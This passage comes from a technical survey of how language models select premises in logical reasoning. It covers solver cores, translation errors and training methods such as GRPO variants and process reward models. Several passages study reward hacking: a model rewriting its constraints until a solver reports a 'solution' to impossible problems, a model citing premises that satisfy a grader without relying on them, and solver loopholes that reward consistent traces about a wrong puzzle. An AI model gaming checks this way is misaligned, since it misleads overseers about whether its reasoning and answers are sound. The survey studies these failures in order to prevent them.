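In CoTu, the output stage supplies the premise numbers after Z3 reaches its verdict. The solver therefore protects the deduction, but the list of premises still depends on the language model, which can cite P5 even when the verdict is sound. Tran and colleagues leave linking the cited numbers more closely to the Z3 program for future work.

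One finalist in the 2025 competition turned the solver's logical steps into an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues report that this worked well for questions that depended heavily on regulations but less well when the text was ambiguous or loosely structured.

### Getting the premises from the solver

Solvers can often report which premises they used. When a set of formulas cannot all be true together, any subset that still cannot all be true is an *unsatisfiable core*. In Ada's case, the premises contradict the assumption that she can't enter the store room, so the premises in the core are enough to prove that she can.

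A core can still contain redundant premises. *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* (Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski) explains that Z3 returns the statements its proof used and doesn't try to reduce them. If the proof includes unnecessary steps, every premise used in those steps also enters the core. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) notes that solvers may even return the whole set of statements.

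A program can make a core minimal like any other support, by removing premises one at a time and keeping only those the contradiction needs. Suppose the solver returned P1, P2, P3 and P5 for Ada, along with the assumption that she cannot enter. The solver probably wouldn't include the premise about the bicycle in such a simple problem, but it could.

| Premise removed | Premises left | Still a contradiction? | Result |
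| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1, Ada is a lab member | P2, P3, P5 | No | Keep P1 |
| P2, lab members hold a key card | P1, P3, P5 | No | Keep P2 |
| P3, a key card opens the store room | P1, P2, P5 | No | Keep P3 |
| P5, Ada owns a bicycle | P1, P2, P3 | Yes | Discard P5 |

The result is {P1, P2, P3}, the minimal support from the start of this report. One pass is enough, because a premise that was necessary in a larger set is still necessary after the program discards others.

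On 498 benchmark problems, Guthmann and colleagues' tool reduced the size of Z3's cores by 45% on average. It took about 30 seconds on average, while Z3 took 2.5 seconds to produce its original core. But the tool was removing small logical clauses, and one statement can produce many of them. To reduce a core of ten regulations, a program would need at most ten extra checks.

Software verification gives some indication of how often the extra premises in cores matter. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) used Z3's cores to judge which parts of 252 verified programs their proofs needed. Before minimization, the tool wrongly classified only three unnecessary preconditions (conditions that must hold before a program runs) as required. After minimization, it made no such errors. Results might differ for regulations.

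Silva and colleagues also found that some "for all" statements never appeared in the core, even when the proof needed them, because the link between the program and Z3's formulas was incomplete. A citation based on such a core would skip a premise. Regulations consist largely of "for all" statements, so a pipeline should give Z3 one labeled formula for each premise and check that no labels are lost.

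#### What a minimal core can't settle

A problem can have more than one minimal core. When Ada also has a visitor pass, removing premises in numerical order leaves {P6, P7}, while starting with P6 leaves {P1, P2, P3}. Whether a correct citation matches the gold set can therefore depend on the order of removal. Finding the smallest core is much harder than finding a minimal one, and the smallest core may not match the gold set either.

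Contradictory premises cause a different problem, since anything follows from them and a core may contain nothing relevant to the question. Tran and colleagues put the test for "entailed" first in their definition, so every claim would get that verdict if the regulations were contradictory. The solution, as in FoVer, is to test the premises alone. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a case in which a 4-billion-parameter model found that both a claim and its negation contradicted the premises. The model then tested the premises alone and correctly reported that they were inconsistent.

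An "uncertain" verdict has no core, because there is no contradiction to explain. A system can still point to relevant rules, but no set of premises settles the claim. Apart from those exceptions, replacing the premise numbers from CoTu's output stage with a minimal core would be a simple test of how many of its citation errors a solver could prevent.

### Errors in the translation

Neither the verdict nor the core can be more reliable than the formulas. Tran and colleagues say so explicitly: their proof that the verdict is sound assumes a faithful translation. An invented or dropped premise has different effects depending on whether the task is to prove a claim or to find a solution, such as a work schedule:

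| Translation error | Proving a claim | Finding a schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a premise | An unsupported claim may count as proved | A possible schedule may seem impossible |
| Drops a premise | A provable claim may become uncertain | The schedule may break a stated rule |

Labels can expose some invented premises. Suppose the translator adds the rule that all lab members can enter the store room. The minimal core could then be P1 and the new rule, and a program would detect that the rule has no number in the original list. But if the translator gives the new rule as its translation of P4, which is about the Monday meeting, the core will list P1 and P4. Both labels are in the original list, so only someone who compares the formula for P4 with the original sentence would notice the error.

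Small omissions can be hard to judge. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues' dataset, one regulation concerns students enrolled in the course who complete at least 80% of the assignments, but the official formula omits the enrollment condition. One correct answer relies on this rule without stating that the student is enrolled. Most readers would assume so, but a strict translation of the regulation would leave the answer unproved.

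#### Using a core to repair a translation

*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) used minimal cores to help models correct their translations of 77 test problems, which included scheduling, seating and graph coloring. When a translation had no solution, the system showed the model the smallest conflicting group of constraints it had found in that translation. The model could then correct a constraint or report that the problem was impossible.

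In one scheduling problem, the seven constraints in the core were the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on six workers' shifts. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than it was in the text. After the model corrected it, the solver found a valid schedule.

The core mattered most for the weaker of the two models tested. There were only 14 impossible problems, and this model produced a "solution" to 11 of them (79%) when it saw only the solver's message, compared with 1 (7%) when it also saw the core. Without the core, the model tended to keep changing its constraints until the solver returned a solution. A solver therefore doesn't prevent invented solutions if the model can rewrite the problem after seeing the result.

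This method also can't detect every bad translation. If the model drops a constraint and the remaining ones have a solution, there is no contradiction and so no core.

The stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, was most accurate on these problems without a solver, scoring 98.7% with chain of thought, compared with 84.4% with a solver and 89.6% with a solver and core-based repair. All the solver pipeline's initial errors were in scheduling, where the model had to translate rules about the number of workers. Sarkar therefore argues that the solver is useful for proving that a solution is optimal or that none exists, not for improving accuracy.

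### Premises that the text leaves out

Puzzles and university regulations suit solvers because they state most of their rules, whereas ordinary arguments leave much unstated. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) gives the example of an argument that landfills are bad for handling trash because they produce a lot of odor. The argument needs a further premise, such as "odor is a negative environmental impact". Even with that premise, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a method with one bad effect could still be good overall.

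Contracts fall between puzzles and everyday arguments. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabeled examples from real nondisclosure agreements according to strict logic. They changed 89 labels from entailment or contradiction to neutral, their term for uncertain, and only 18 in the other direction. In one example, an agreement allows confidential information to be used only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This does not strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state why it was disclosed.

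They then compared a plain prompt with two methods that translate the contract into logic. Z3 gives the verdict in one method, and the language model gives it in the other. Always choosing the most common label would score 48%.

| Model | Plain prompt | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas | Unusable Z3 programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
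| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Z3 improved on the plain prompt only for Claude. Unusable programs explain part of the loss for the other models, but Z3 also changed the kinds of error they made. With Z3, GPT-OSS-120B drew fewer unsupported conclusions but missed more of the supported ones. The share of examples it judged entailed when they were neutral fell from 17.4% to 8.2%, which is more than unusable programs can explain. The share it judged neutral when they were entailed rose from 6.5% to 18.1%. The published error types for Claude and Llama do not add up to their total error rates, so GPT-OSS-120B is a safer example.

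Letting the model judge the formulas gave higher accuracy than Z3, but it removes the solver's guarantee that the verdict follows from the formulas. The models' verdicts often differed from those Z3 gave when the researchers ran the programs, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding invalid programs). A pipeline should therefore run the solver, as CoTu does, rather than rely on a model to predict its output.

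Wang and colleagues asked the models to write down any assumptions that the contract's context required. Without them, the solver often couldn't reach a conclusion that a lawyer would accept. But the models also added rules with no basis in the text, such as obligations that continue after a contract ends. People also disagree about what a text implies. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text entailed a claim or left it open.

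For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose finding the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict from neutral to entailed or contradicted, then showing it to a lawyer. In the confidentiality example, the lawyer would see the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. A language model might still have to suggest the assumptions, but the lawyer could reject an invented one before relying on the answer.

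## Can training make models use the right premises?

Checkers and solvers correct a model from outside. Training tries to change what the model writes, and many recent methods build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, GRPO samples a group of traces, gives each a reward R and computes its *advantage*:

A = (R − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

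A positive advantage makes every token in the trace more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight traces about Ada and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four traces are sound, two reach the right answer through the invented door code, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so all six traces with right answers get the same advantage, 0.58, including the two that use the door code. If all eight answers were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, however many traces were unsound.

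Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how sound their reasoning is. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on logic problems with and without a reward for steps that a solver could confirm. On hard problems, removing the reward lowered accuracy only from 92.6% to 90.3%, but the share of steps that passed the solver's check fell from 93.6% to 82.5%.

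### Practice on made-up logic

An earlier approach changed the training examples instead of the reward. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) trained models on computer-generated proofs about things like "Foo stars", so that remembered facts were no help. Each problem had up to 20 distractors, including some that were almost usable. If a proof needed the rule "F implies H", a distractor might be "F and G together imply H", which is useless without G.

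Morishita and colleagues included these near misses because models in their early experiments often concluded H from F alone. Ordinary proofs show a model when it may draw a conclusion but not when it lacks a premise, so training on near misses targets skipped premises more directly.

On 31 benchmarks, the gains were up to 30 points in logic and up to 10 points in mathematics and coding, including for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a group of miscellaneous tasks, the gains were at most 2 points. The higher scores could come from better choices of premises, better deductions, or both.

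Zhou and colleagues later compared training on proofs in ordinary language with training on proofs in logical symbols. Models trained on ordinary language did well across many benchmarks but had trouble keeping their steps strictly minimal.

### Learning to stop

Models often fill a gap in a problem instead of pointing it out. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a method called GRIL to train small models to ask for the missing premise. They trained the models on mathematics problems, half of which were complete and half of which lacked one sentence containing a number.

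If the model flags that an incomplete problem lacks information, the training program supplies the missing sentence and the model can continue. The reward is 0.3 × detection + 0.7 × solution. The detection part halves with each turn the model takes before flagging the gap, and a penalty discourages requests for information when the problem is complete.

These are the shares of incomplete GSM8K problems that each version detected. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on example responses.

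| Model | Untrained | Warned in the prompt | Imitation | GRIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |

The jump from 4.6% to 90.8% is the comparison most favorable to GRIL. For the other three models, a warning in the prompt produced most of the improvement, and GRIL added 5 to 8 points. GRIL had a clearer advantage in solving the problem after the model received the missing sentence. Qwen2.5-3B solved 73.5% of the problems with GRIL, 62.7% with imitation and 54.9% with only a warning.

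On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, the published precision and recall imply that the trained 1.5B model questioned about 3.5% of the complete ones, so the models did not get these results by asking about everything. The 1.5B model's score on the standard GSM8K test also rose from 52.0% to 69.7%. Ordinary practice could explain much of that gain, because half the training problems were complete and the model was rewarded for answering them correctly.

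A model flags a gap by writing "insufficient information", so a high detection rate doesn't show that it can identify which premise is missing. The training also doesn't cover the harder case in which the question contains a made-up price.

### Training on shorter traces

Redundant steps call for a different remedy. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* removes them from the traces that a model learns to imitate. Let S be a trace, y the correct answer, and S′ a version of S in which someone has replaced one step and a model has continued from there. The paper defines three quantities:

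- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that using S would have produced the right answer in a case where the model originally got it wrong.
- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that using S′ would have produced a wrong answer in a case where S led to the right one.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the chance that the answer is right with S and wrong with S′, or P(A_S = y, A_S′ ≠ y).

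If S always leads to the right answer, PNS simplifies to 1 − P(A = y | do(S′)), where do(S′) means making the model use S′. This is the rate at which the altered trace fails, and a program can estimate it:

1. Replace the step with an alternative.
2. Have a model continue from the replacement several times, without restating the original step or the steps after it.
3. Have a model score each continuation for correctness and coherence.
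4. Subtract the average score from 1, and keep the step only if the result exceeds a threshold.

If three of four continuations succeed, the step's PNS is 0.25. Banning restatements of the original step is better than just deleting the step, because a model can often derive a deleted step again. But if every continuation succeeds by switching to another proof, such as from one based on Emma's PIN to one based on her security escort, the step scores zero and the program drops it, leaving a hole in the original proof. The researchers checked the final training traces by hand, which should have caught many such holes.

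They fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces and, separately, on the same traces before pruning. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: unpruned | Accuracy: pruned | Tokens: original | Tokens: unpruned | Tokens: pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4% | 81.6% | 78.2% | 1,442 | 1,457 | 912 |
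| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.6% | 82.8% | 91.7% | 1,325 | 1,446 | 1,041 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% | 1,744 | 2,043 | 1,031 |

Training on pruned traces shortened responses by 21% to 41% without lowering accuracy below that of the original models. The comparison with unpruned traces is less reliable, because training on unpruned traces badly damaged the Phi model for reasons that may have little to do with redundancy.

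#### What pruning might remove

Pruning can lower accuracy, as the first row of the table shows. The DeepSeek model scored 3.4 points higher on MATH-500 with unpruned traces, perhaps because they contained useful checks. But this was the only one of 12 comparisons, across three models and four benchmarks, in which unpruned traces gave higher accuracy.

Accuracy on these benchmarks may not show all the harm that pruning does. A check matters most when an earlier step is wrong, and a program that prunes only successful traces processes few such cases. A better test would insert an error into a trace and compare how often models trained on pruned and unpruned traces recover. *LogicTrack* avoids part of the problem by keeping examples of backtracking in its fine-tuning data.

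### Rewarding the use of evidence

Process rewards give credit for the reasoning as well as the answer. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, applied them to *abductive reasoning*, which looks for the best explanation of some observations. Their reward is the average of three scores:

- *Correctness* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- *Evidence coverage* is the share of the observed details that the trace accounts for.
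- *Direction* is 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it assumes the explanation first, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges coverage and direction. For one problem, Salimi and colleagues show three traces from different points in training, all with the right answer, so a reward for correctness alone would treat them the same. In the earliest, the model assumed its explanation and accounted for none of three details, which would earn a third of the maximum. In the last, it accounted for all three in the right direction and earned the maximum.

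In another problem, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling. The options are that he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained with all three rewards chose the penny, while a model trained only for correctness chose the star and invented the premise that he had seen it reflected in the water.

Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,400 examples. Models trained with the full reward scored on average 7.4 points higher than the original models and 2.7 points higher than models trained for correctness alone, so most of the gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on abductive problems.

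For one model, coverage rose from 33.1% to 39.1% with correctness-only training and to 52.9% with the full reward. The number of explanations considered per trace fell slightly with correctness-only training, from 1.22 to 1.16, but rose to 1.53 with the full reward. Training for better reasoning can therefore increase exploration as well as shorten traces.

Coverage has the same weakness as recall because it penalizes a trace for ignoring evidence but not for adding an invented fact. If the context includes distractors, coverage could also reward a trace for mentioning an irrelevant fact, such as Ada's bicycle.

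### Rewarding agreement between traces

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, studied errors in which a model gets a fact wrong during reasoning but right when asked about it separately. They call these errors *context-sensitive factual hallucinations*. In Qwen3-4B models, these errors accounted for nearly 70% of the cases in which a hallucination led to a wrong answer.

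If a model has learned a fact, most of its traces should state it correctly. Hu and colleagues' method, SSC-GRPO, therefore compares each step with the other traces in its GRPO group. The model being trained scores each comparison +1 if the other trace supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 if it does neither. Traces with right answers count four times as much as traces with wrong ones. Steps with more agreement than the average for their trace get a slightly higher advantage. A step two standard deviations above that average gets a 10% higher advantage if the trace's advantage is positive.

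On three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, SSC-GRPO beat the next-best method by 1.0 to 1.8 points on average across seven benchmarks. More than half of the largest lead came from AIME 2025, where the difference was equivalent to two of 30 problems. The comparisons between traces lengthened each training step by 43% to 46%.

Training reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct's context-sensitive errors from 22.8% to 16.9% of all cases. Hu and colleagues did not report this figure for ordinary GRPO, so the step rewards may not explain the whole reduction. Errors that contradicted the context rose slightly, from 7.1% to 7.7%.

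Traces can also agree on a premise that has no support. If every trace about Ada invents the same door code, that code scores well. The method is therefore better suited to occasional mistakes than to invented facts that a model repeats.

### Rewards from a solver

PROOF-R1, the method of Zhang and colleagues, comes closest to rewarding traces for meeting the definition of validity. The model lists the premises, conclusion and rule for each step. A solver tests whether the listed premises entail the conclusion, and later steps may cite the conclusion only if it passes. A step earns a reward of 0.1 if it has the right format but its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step fails a further check, and 1 if it passes every check.

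A step that skips a premise fails the solver's test, and a step that invents a fact fails because the fact has no valid label. The bicycle example passes both tests, so only the separate check of the rule could catch it.

The program then works backward from the answer through the cited premises. Only steps on a path to the answer share in the reward for a correct answer. "Ada attends the Monday meeting" would not, though it could still be rewarded for being valid. Removing this restriction lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hard problems from 92.6% to 89.6%, while the proportion of steps that followed from their premises stayed at 93.6%.

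*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPRING, a method that rewards steps that add information. A valid step is *novel* if it neither restates a premise nor already follows from earlier steps and the puzzle's general rules. A solver also penalizes contradictions.

Qwen3-4B trained with SPRING solved 73.7% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, which involve matching people with attributes, compared with 67.3% for the best answer-only training. Without the novelty reward, the model solved 61.4%, and its successful traces averaged 35 steps instead of 22. Nearly all the steps in those longer traces were valid, so checking validity alone would not have flagged the extra steps.

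A conclusion can be valid and novel without being useful, though, as the one about the Monday meeting is. A second proof of something already established also receives no novelty reward, even if it is a useful check.

Solver rewards are also harder to apply when the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement. *VeriLogic* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to reward proofs for problems whose answer is "True" or "False", but gives no such reward for "Unknown", which is often the right answer when a premise is missing.

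### Can reward models recognize these errors?

Many problems are hard to translate into logic, so developers also train *process reward models* to score steps written in ordinary language. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models detect particular errors. They had GPT-4o insert such errors into correct solutions to mathematics problems, then checked a tenth of the results by hand. Random guessing scores 50 on this test.

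| Scorer | Redundant steps | Missing prerequisites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source process reward models, average | 50.5 | 54.4 |
| Proprietary language models, average | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| People | 80.2 | 81.6 |

The process reward models detected redundancy barely better than chance. This is not very surprising, because many such models learn to predict whether a step is correct, and a redundant step can be correct. Missing prerequisites are more worrying because they leave a gap in the argument. Some models also approved most steps, whether good or bad. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the good steps but caught only 21.2% of the bad ones.

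*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because Song and colleagues built PRMBench from that dataset. Song and colleagues' own results include at least one such model, but it scored only 52.0 overall, so training on PRM800K gave it little advantage.

Song and colleagues also used seven reward models to choose the best of eight solutions. A reward model's skill at finding faulty steps barely correlated with its success at picking right answers (−0.05). They take this to suggest that training against such models could encourage reward hacking, in which the trained model raises its score without doing the task better. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since the seven models' success rates differed by only 2.4 points. Their low error-detection scores are a stronger reason for concern.

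### Writing for the grader

A model can learn to cite premises that satisfy a grader without relying on them. This can happen with PROOF-R1 because the model writes a free-form analysis before its labeled steps, and the solver checks only the steps. Other formats that let a model think first have the same weakness. Training that makes information flow through the written reasoning addresses this.

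SPRING has a different loophole because the model translates the clues itself. If it mistranslates a clue and the altered puzzle still has one solution, the solver will accept deductions from the wrong puzzle. Under the published formula, such a trace could score up to 0.60 with a wrong answer, compared with 1.55 for a fully correct trace. The accuracy reward reduces this problem but doesn't remove the incentive to write a consistent trace about the wrong puzzle.

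The risk is greater when a language model is the grader. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that they used similar model judgments for training and for measuring improvement. The rise in coverage might therefore partly reflect wording that the judge scores highly. Their gains in accuracy don't have this problem, because the program compares final answers with known correct ones.

### Which gains carry over to new tasks?

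| Method | Tests outside the training data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRIL, Qiu and colleagues | Fact and common-sense questions with premises removed | Better detection and more correct answers |
| PROOF-R1, Zhang and colleagues | FOLIO and ProofWriter | Steps confirmed by the solver rose from 64.5% to 82.6% and from 77.1% to 97.6% |
| CEDAR-GRPO, Salimi and colleagues | 11 tasks, including diagnosis and debugging | 2.7 points above correctness-only training |
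| SSC-GRPO, Hu and colleagues | TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 0.9 to 2.6 points above GRPO |
| Pruned traces | GSM8K | Responses 1% to 45% shorter; accuracy changed by −1.3 to +6.3 points |
| SPRING, Ali and colleagues | None | – |

PROOF-R1 provides the best evidence that training can make reasoning steps more reliable on unfamiliar problems. Some FOLIO proofs needed kinds of rules that were absent from training. Accuracy on FOLIO rose by only two points, so most of the benefit was sounder traces. But the problems came with every premise in formal logic as well as English, which removes the translation errors that affect other solver-based systems.

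GRIL also improved detection of missing premises in problems that Fan and colleagues had built separately. The detection rate rose from 45% to 71.8% on their GSM8K problems and from 30% to 99% on formulas whose variables had no values. Like the problems used in GRIL's training, these all had missing premises, so they didn't test whether the model could reject a false one.

There is less evidence about redundant premises. The pruned traces did not come from GSM8K, so the shorter responses on that dataset suggest that models learned to omit some unnecessary steps. The remaining steps could still cite premises they don't need. A direct test would give the trained models new problems with distractors and measure the precision and recall of their citations.
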